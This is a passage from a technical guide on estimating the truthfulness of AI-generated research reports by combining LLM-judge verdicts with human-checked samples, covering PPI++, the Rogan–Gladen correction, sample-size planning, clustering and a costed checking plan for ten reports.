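Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen claims from the running example and find 184 (92%) true. The judge accepted 181 of those 200 (90.5%) but only 704 of the other 800 (88.0%), which suggests that the sample was slightly better than the rest. The best weight is 0.44, so the estimate is 92% + 0.44 × (88.0% − 90.5%), or 90.9%.

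The weight depends on how informative the judge's verdicts are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate it for yes-or-no verdicts. Subtract the percentage of rejected claims that are true from the percentage of accepted claims that are true, then multiply the difference by the fraction of claims that nobody checked. In the full running example, 96.6% of accepted claims and 39.1% of rejected claims are true. The difference is 57.5 percentage points, and multiplying it by the unchecked fraction, 0.8, gives a weight of 0.46. If the judge guesses, the two percentages are equal and the weight is zero.

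Chen and colleagues also describe an equivalent method that is easy to do by hand:

| | Checked by people | Found true | Share true | In all 1,000 | Estimated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 181 | 176 | 97.2% | 885 | 861 |
| Judge rejects | 19 | 8 | 42.1% | 115 | 48 |
| Total | 200 | 184 | 92.0% | 1,000 | 909 |

The result is again 90.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the same labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People labeled 184 claims true, of which the judge accepted 176, and 16 false, of which it rejected 11. This gives a sensitivity of 0.957, a specificity of 0.688 and a corrected share of true claims of 88.9%.

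PPI++ requires people to check a random sample of the claims, because the method assumes that the checked and unchecked claims differ only by chance. The labels must also be separate from any that the developers used to improve the judge, as Arawjo points out. If the developers rewrote the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the 200 claims, the judge will look more accurate on those claims than it is on the rest.

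### Four ways to use 200 labels

The table below compares the methods in the running example, assuming human labels on 200 randomly chosen claims and judge verdicts on all 1,000. The last column shows how many human labels would give an equally narrow interval without a judge.

| Method | 95% interval (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.2 | 90 |
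| Original PPI (λ = 1) | ±4.4 | 180 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.46) | ±3.5 | 285 |

With human labels alone, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200). PPI++ multiplies the variance under the square root by 1 − ρ²(1 − 200/1,000), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here, ρ² is 0.37.

The Rogan–Gladen figure comes from Lee and colleagues' formula, which treats the calibration set as separate from the 1,000 claims. Accounting for their overlap would narrow the interval to about ±5.2 points, still wider than the interval from human labels alone.

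All four intervals are calculated as if the 1,000 claims were independent and sampled from what the systems usually write. If a tester cares only about these ten reports, the intervals shrink to ±3.7 points for human labels alone and ±2.9 for PPI++, because the tester already knows the answer for a fifth of the claims.

None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels. The experts in Huang and colleagues' study probably accepted about 87% of the true test claims and 44% of the false ones. If people with those error rates labeled a large sample from the running example, they would label about 83% of the claims true, and PPI++ would move the judge's score toward 83% instead of the true rate of 90%. Having people give a blind first verdict and then look at the evidence would therefore improve both the labels and the correction.

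### When it is better to ignore the judge

The Rogan–Gladen correction does badly here because it uses the 200 labels only to measure the judge's errors. It doesn't use the fact that about 180 of the 200 claims were true, which is the most direct evidence in the sample. Dividing by J also magnifies small mistakes in the estimated error rates. For example, if the sample by chance gives the judge a sensitivity of 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected share rises from 90% to 92.9%.

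Giving the judge more claims to grade doesn't fix this. With unlimited verdicts and a separate calibration set of 200, the interval is still ±5.4 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels in a large calibration set and with unlimited judge verdicts:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ)·*q*₀(1 − *q*₀) + θ·*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

In the running example, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.15, so the labels alone are better. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 93% to meet the condition when 90% of the claims are true, and at least 85% when half are true. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and none met the condition. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the inexpensive GPT-4.1-mini met it.

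Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen correction is never more precise than even the original PPI, unless the judge is perfect. In their test on Chatbot Arena data, with human votes for 10% of the comparisons, Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they gave almost no information about which model people preferred. PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, using the human votes alone. Each test had only 41 to 49 of these, which on a close contest would give a 90% interval about 0.25 wide. The judges were weak, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46, so PPI++ could gain little from them.

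Angelopoulos and colleagues say that PPI++ is essentially never worse than human labels alone, since it can set the weight on the judge's scores near zero when the judge is poor. This holds for large samples. In a small sample, chance also affects the weight, and Arawjo's software does not apply the method to fewer than 15 labels.

An expensive judge should also do more than avoid harm. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in the simulations made a human sample worth about 1.5 times its size. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The same judge can meet the 0.4 target on some reports and miss it on others. With DeepFact-Eval's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 76%, ρ² is 0.42 when 61% of the claims are true and 0.25 when 90% are. In a set of 1,000 claims, 200 human labels would be worth about 300 in the first case and 250 in the second.

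Grading the better set at $1.16 a verdict would cost $1,160 and add the equivalent of 50 human labels. Collecting 50 more human labels instead would cost about $650, at the $13 per claim estimated for Huang and colleagues' benchmark. If only the average matters, the money would be better spent on human checking. The judge's verdicts have other uses, though, such as helping an editor choose which sentences to recheck.

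*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings in a study of AI and occupations. Adding the judges' scores to the human ratings improved precision only slightly, and recalibrating the scores first did not consistently improve it further.

The raw score can even be closer to the truth than a corrected one. In the running example, its typical error from bias and chance combined is about 1.8 points, which is similar to the error for PPI++ and smaller than the roughly 3.2 points for Rogan–Gladen. The raw score does this well by luck, because 90% of the claims are true, which is close to the rate at which the judge's mistakes cancel. If only 60% were true, the raw score would be about nine points too high, and nobody could know that without labels.

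### One calibration set for two systems

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every system it grades would avoid the expense of labeling a new sample for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this approach on answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges assessed whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels.

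In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods estimated Gemma's lead as follows.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration set for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a half-size set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
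| PPI++, a full set for each model | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger while the result still looked certain. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern, with a raw difference of −11.5 points and a shared correction of −21.8.

The cause was that the judge treated the two models differently. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. When both models share a calibration set, the specificity cancels out of the comparison and the corrected difference is simply

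(raw score of A − raw score of B) / J.

Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. J is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so applying the same correction to both models widens the gap between them but cannot change their order. If the raw scores rank the models wrongly, the corrected scores will too.

The same thing could easily happen with research reports. Suppose 85% of system A's claims are true and 90% of system B's are, but B relies more on subscription journals that the judge can't open. The judge's specificity is 0.70 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. The raw scores are 85.3% for A and 79.5% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 85% and 76%, so the better system appears nine points worse.

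PPI++ got the direction of the difference right in biology, but three of its four intervals across the two judges did not contain the true value of 4.8 points. All four intervals came from the same random split of the questions, so one unlucky draw may explain the misses. The misses are still a reason to be cautious when J is close to zero.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, that is clear evidence against using a shared correction, but an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify one. In mathematics, the interval included zero and the two models were almost tied (+0.3 points), yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

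Two systems can have the same J and still need different corrections. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.95 and 0.70 for one system but 0.90 and 0.75 for the other, J is 0.65 for both. Correcting the second system's score with the first system's rates would give an estimate of 82% when the true share is 90%. Testers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity as well as J.

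### When the reports change

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that its calibration set doesn't need to contain the same share of true claims as the reports it corrects. Suppose people measure the judge's error rates on reports in which 90% of claims are true, and only 80% are true in next month's reports. The judge scores the new reports at 82%, and the correction returns (0.82 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65, or 80%.

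With the old labels, PPI++ would start from the old human average of 90%. At a weight of 0.46, it would estimate 90% + 0.46 × (82% − 88.5%), or 87%. The weight would have to be 1/J, or 1.54, to give the right answer from old labels, and Fiedler shows that PPI++ then becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction. The extra precision of PPI++ comes only from fresh labels for the system under test.

Lee and colleagues defend their choice of Rogan–Gladen by arguing that testers often label a calibration set once and then grade new batches for months, and that the same judge with the same prompt may well keep the same error rates while the quality of the reports changes. Stable error rates are plausible for a series of similar reports from one system, but much less so when the topic changes or when developers tune the system to the judge.

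The system described earlier that deletes every claim the judge rejects is an extreme case. Its remaining claims were 93% true, but the judge scored them 100%. Correcting that score with the old error rates gives 0.70/0.65, or 108%. Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible results like this mean the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Rounding the answer down to 100% would hide that warning. Less extreme changes to a system produce believable numbers, so they don't reveal the mismatch.

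PPI++ with a separate random sample from each system is safer for comparing a few systems. Rogan–Gladen makes more sense for following one system over time, if people occasionally label new claims to check whether the judge's error rates have changed.

### Setting limits on the judge's error rates

Several methods from 2026 try to get more from a small sample by assuming that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits. In the simplest version, which needs no new statistics, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on sensitivity and specificity to calculate limits on the true share. If a judge with sensitivity between 0.90 and 0.98 and specificity between 0.60 and 0.80 scores a set of reports 88.5%, the true share must be between 84% and 98%, ignoring chance variation in the score. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require knowing the exact error rates.

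In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true share and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within limits. They set the limits from the human labels, so a larger sample gives tighter limits. Limits that exclude the real error rates bias the result, and Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random variation. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which makes the typical error only about 5% smaller. Estimating separate error rates for claims on which the judge was more and less confident reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

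The gains were largest when labels were scarce. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) found the same in simulations, where limits on the judge's error rates helped most when there were fewer than 50 human labels. But a tester with so few labels also has the least evidence for checking whether those limits are right.

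## How many claims should people check, and which ones?

How many claims people should check depends on what the results will be used to decide. Roughly estimating one system's truthfulness requires checking far fewer claims than choosing between two good systems or ruling out a rare but dangerous mistake. The figures below assume that about 90% of claims are true, that people check a random sample without a judge's help, and that errors are independent.

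| Goal | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| Estimate one system's truthfulness to within 5 points | about 140 |
| Estimate it to within 2 points | about 860 |
| Tell a 90% truthful system from an 80% one | about 200 from each |
| Tell a 90% truthful system from an 85% one | about 680 from each |
| Show that under 1% of claims contain a serious error | about 300, with no serious errors |
| Show that under 0.1% do | about 3,000, with no serious errors |

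The comparisons between systems allow an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

### Kim's planning formula

A judge can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate truthfulness. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such a study:

1/*n*∗ = (1/*N*) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − *R*²)].

- *N* is the number of claims the judge grades.
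- π (pi) is the fraction of those claims that people also check, so people check *n* = π × *N* claims.
- *R*² is the squared correlation between people's verdicts and the verdicts predicted from the judge's. It is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one.
- *n*∗ is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

The 1 in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people checked all *N* claims. The other term is the price of relying on the judge for the rest. The formula agrees with the one for PPI++ in the previous section, and solving it for *n* gives the number of labels to collect:

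*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N*/*n*∗ − 1)/(1 − *R*²)].

Suppose a study needs the precision that *n*∗ = 200 human labels would give, and *R*² is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 items, people need to check only 65. As the judge grades more items, that number falls toward a floor of *n*∗(1 − *R*²), which here is 60.

In the running example, *R*² is only about 0.37, so 200 human labels and 1,000 judge verdicts give the same precision as about 285 human labels alone. With those 1,000 verdicts, about 136 human labels would match the precision of 200 alone. Having the judge grade another 1,000 claims would save only about five more human labels, and even unlimited verdicts would leave 125 to collect.

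*N* is the number of claims, so running the judge again on the same claims doesn't increase it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

The formula's weak point is *R*², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. A pilot of 50 claims might include five false ones. If the judge accepts 43 of the 45 true claims, the estimate of *R*² is 0.15, 0.31 or 0.49 depending on whether it catches two, three or four of the false ones. Kim recommends planning with a low value or trying a range. If a tester plans for 0.37 and the real value is 0.2, the 136 labels will give the precision of about 164 labels instead of 200.

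### A judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If at least half of the judge's verdicts are correct, but the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, *R*² can't exceed 0.5, so people have to check at least half as many items as they would without a judge. The limit applies to every unbiased correction method that combines a random human sample with yes-or-no verdicts, however many verdicts the judge gives.

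In the running example, a judge that is no more accurate than the 90% truthful system it checks makes at least 100 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts. At best, it catches all 100 false claims and wrongly rejects 100 true ones, so half the claims it rejects are true. The *R*² between its verdicts and the human labels is then 0.44, which means that each human label, combined with the judge's verdicts, is worth at most 1.8 human labels used alone.

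The limit is higher for a judge that is more accurate than the system. If the judge makes a fraction ε (epsilon) as many mistakes as the system, each label could be worth up to 2/ε. The running example's judge makes 75 mistakes while the reports contain 100, so the limit is 2.7. That is a best case, and the judge's actual *R*² makes each label worth at most 1.6. When Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no judges on exam questions and chatbot answers, the value of a label stayed below two except when leading models graded a much weaker one.

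Verifiers that search might exceed the limit of two, because larger savings in labels are possible when judging is much easier than the original task, and checking one claim with a fresh search is probably easier than researching a whole report. Dorner and colleagues didn't test such verifiers, but the published error rates for DeepFact-Eval suggest that search alone isn't enough. It was 83.4% accurate on claims of which 61% were true. The limit of two didn't apply there, but each label used with the verifier would still be worth at most about 1.7 labels used without it. On reports with 90% true claims, the same error rates would make the verifier 87% accurate, so the limit would apply, and each label would be worth at most 1.3. To exceed two on such reports, a verifier with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be about 93%.

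### Ten reports are a small sample

The formulas so far treat each claim as a separate piece of evidence, but claims in the same report often share errors. If a system misreads one important source, it may get five claims wrong at once. Kish's design effect, a formula from 1965 that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, measures how much this matters:

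design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of claims checked per report and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same report. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims they are worth. With 20 claims from each of ten reports and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so 200 claims count as about 103. The margin of error grows from ±4.2 to ±5.8 points.

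| Reports | Claims checked per report | Total checked | Worth, in independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 103 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 167 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 190 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 168 |

Checking five claims in each of 40 reports is therefore about as informative as checking all 1,000 claims in ten reports. Judge verdicts don't make up for a lack of reports either. Adding 1,000 of them to 200 human labels from the same ten reports raises the total only from 103 to about 120. Generating more reports usually costs much less than having people check more claims.

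This applies to conclusions about the system that wrote the reports. If a tester cares only about these ten reports, it doesn't matter how other reports from the system might have differed, and checking 20 random claims from each of the ten is a good design.

The correlation of 0.05 between claims in the same report is an assumption, and the real figure could be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured 0.171, so its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716, and the published confidence intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. Repeated answers to one prompt may resemble each other more than different claims in one report do. A pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation from how much scores vary between reports. If 90%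 of claims are true and people check 20 per report, the scores would have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points from chance alone, or 9.4 with a correlation of 0.05.

### Comparing two systems

To compare two systems, a tester should give both the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Arawjo recommends labeling the same randomly chosen items for every system, with at least 30 labels for each. Two research reports rarely contain the same claims, so the shared items have to be the questions. The tester can calculate the difference in truthfulness between the systems on each question and average the differences.

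Judges tend to help less with comparing two systems than with scoring one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested judges of AI agents on three benchmarks. On two of them, the typical gain from adding a judge was about half as large for the paired difference between two systems as for a single system's score, and on the third it was smaller still. For example, a judge that makes 100 labels as informative as 140 for one system's score might make them only as informative as 120 for the difference between two systems.

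Clustering can also make a benchmark too small to separate two models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), separating the fourth- and fifth-ranked models on a benchmark seemed to require 432 questions. Accounting for similarities within the benchmark's 14 categories raised that to 13,621, more than the benchmark contained. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), by contrast, found almost no clustering in a large set of human votes on chatbot answers, where few prompts recurred. The systems there were hard to separate because they were so close in quality.

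### Check the rejected claims, and sample the accepted ones

An editor who wants to correct the ten reports should start with the 115 claims the judge rejected. Checking all of them finds 70 of the 100 false claims, while checking 115 random claims would find about 12. But the other 30 false claims are among the 885 that the judge accepted. If nobody samples those, the reports will appear to be 93% true before correction and entirely true afterward, even though each will still contain three false claims on average. A lenient judge can miss a much larger share of the errors. In Tang and Qu's English grammar test, models that had to choose the more natural sentence in each pair missed at least 80% of the bad labels, so reviewing only the pairs they flagged would have left most of the bad labels in place.

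The table compares three ways to allocate 200 human labels among the ten reports. It assumes that people make no mistakes, and the margins apply only to these reports.

| Method | Accepted claims checked | Rejected claims checked | False claims found | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, with PPI++ | 177 | 23 | 20 | ±2.9 |
| Most precise split | 148 | 52 | 37 | ±2.6 |
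| All rejected claims, then a random sample of the rest | 85 | 115 | 73 | ±3.2 |

Checking every rejected claim loses little precision and finds more than three times as many errors as checking a random sample. The most precise split is to check 45% of the rejected claims and 17% of the accepted ones, because people's verdicts on rejected claims are harder to predict. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends starting with a simple human sample organized by the automatic scores.

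Dividing claims by topic or type can also help if the judge is more reliable on some than on others. In an example from Kim, a judge grades two groups of 500 items, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 labels takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Using the same sampling rate for both groups would take only slightly more, about 101. A poor split can require far more labels. Reaching the same precision takes 195 if 150 come from the group the judge predicts well and 45 from the other.

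High-risk claims, such as a drug dose, a legal deadline or a figure that the report's recommendation depends on, deserve a check however confident the judge is. The tester can check all of these and a random sample of the rest, but then has to weight the results. Suppose people check all 100 high-risk claims and find 7 false, then check 90 of the other 900 and find 9 false. Each of those 90 represents ten claims, so the estimated total is 7 + (9 × 10) = 97 false claims out of 1,000, or 9.7%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 16 false claims out of the 190 checked, or 8.4%.

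The weights work only if the tester knows each claim's chance of selection. A checker who picks claims that look suspicious may find many errors, but nobody can calculate the overall error rate from those errors.

### When people find no serious errors

Serious errors can remain even when a random sample contains none. If 1% of claims contain one, the chance that 300 random claims include none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample of *n* claims has no serious errors, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. If one of the 300 claims has a serious error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

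*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests that try to make AI models produce harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, that is fairly strong evidence that the rate of harm is 0.5% rather than 1%, because the result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. The same result barely distinguishes 0.05% from 0.1%, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Similarly, checking a few hundred claims can show that serious errors aren't common, but it provides little evidence about errors that occur once in several thousand claims.

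Checkers' own mistakes weaken the evidence further. In Huang and colleagues' study, experts working alone caught about 56% of planted errors. If checkers catch serious errors at that rate, finding none in 300 claims means only that the real rate is below about 1.8%. Clustering also weakens conclusions about the system. With 30 claims from each of ten reports and a correlation of 0.05 between claims in the same report, the 300 claims are equivalent to about 122 independent ones. The limit is then nearly 2.5%, even if checkers miss nothing.

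A random sample is a poor way to protect readers from a rare but dangerous mistake. If only ten claims in a report could cause serious harm, it is better to check all ten.

### Checking for omissions

People can't find omissions by sampling the reports' own claims. They need a separate sample from a list of what the reports should contain, such as the facts Jafari and colleagues extract from documents found by a search. If people check 100 random items and find that the reports cover 70, the estimated completeness is 70%, give or take 9 points. The sample should include items the judge marked as covered as well as those it marked as missing, because a judge can mistake a passing mention for an answer.

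The list can have gaps too. Before seeing it, a specialist can write down the points a good answer must include. If specialists write 100 such points for ten questions and 15 aren't on the lists, the lists omit about 15% of what the specialists consider essential, and a report could score high on them while missing those points.

### When to check again

Human labels remain useful for different lengths of time depending on what changes.

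| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge or its instructions | Run the new judge on the claims people have already labeled |
| The system that writes the reports | Label a fresh random sample of its claims |
| The subject | Label a fresh sample, with checkers who know the subject |
| The facts | Recheck the labels that depend on them |

Testing a new judge on 200 labeled claims costs about $230 at DeepFact-Eval's price and requires no human work. A new version of the agent may require new human labels. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that a judge's error rates can change with the version of the agent, even when the judge stays the same. It recommends keeping a fixed set of items for monitoring the judge, using judges for cheap screening, and collecting current human labels for both the old and new versions before an important release.

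A small random sample may not reveal that a judge has become worse at catching errors. Among 100 new claims, about ten are false. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 70% to 50%, it will catch about five of them instead of seven, which could easily happen by chance. With 100 planted errors, it would catch about 50 instead of 70, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Planted errors are therefore a good routine check for this decline, although real errors may be harder or easier to catch.

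### A plan for ten reports

Suppose an organization wants to decide whether to publish ten reports containing 1,000 claims, and its judge has the error rates of the running example. The plan below assumes that each judge verdict costs $1.16, as with DeepFact-Eval. It also assumes that a person earning $30 an hour needs 25 minutes to check a claim, including a blind verdict and a second look at the evidence, which comes to about $13 a claim. The times for omissions are guesses, and the organization should replace all of these figures with measurements from a pilot.

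| Step | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge grades every claim | 1,000 | $1.16 | $1,160 |
| People check every rejected claim | 115 | $13 | $1,495 |
| People check every accepted claim that is central to a report | 80 | $13 | $1,040 |
| People check a random sample of the other accepted claims | 120 | $13 | $1,560 |
| People check test claims with known answers | 40 | $13 | $520 |
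| Specialists revise a model's list of what belongs in each report (1 hour) | 10 | $30 | $300 |
| People look for the listed items in the reports (5 minutes) | 200 | $2.50 | $500 |
| **Total** | | | **$6,575** |

The plan takes about 175 hours of human work. Having people check all 1,000 claims would take more than 400 hours and cost $13,000, and it would not test for omissions. Hiring specialists at $100 an hour would raise the cost of the plan to about $19,000.

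If the checkers make no mistakes, they might find 70 false claims among those the judge rejected, 3 among the accepted central claims and 4 in the random sample. The 120 sampled claims represent a group of 805, so those 4 errors suggest about 27 in the whole group. The estimated total is 100 false claims, which puts truthfulness at 90%. Because 4 is a small number, the 95% interval is lopsided, from roughly 86% to 92%. The editor can correct the 77 known errors, but about 23 will remain in claims nobody checked.

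The 40 test claims, 20 of which are planted errors, show whether the assumption about the checkers is reasonable. If the checkers catch only 16 of the 20, they have probably missed real errors too, which would make the reports less truthful than estimated.

The plan checks every central claim, but it gives only weak protection against serious errors elsewhere. If the 120 sampled claims contain no serious errors, up to 2.5% of the other accepted claims, or about 20, could still have them. Lowering that limit to 1% would mean checking another 180 claims, which would cost $2,340. The organization should check the rejected and central claims before paying for any of the sampling, because those claims alone may contain enough errors to send the reports back.
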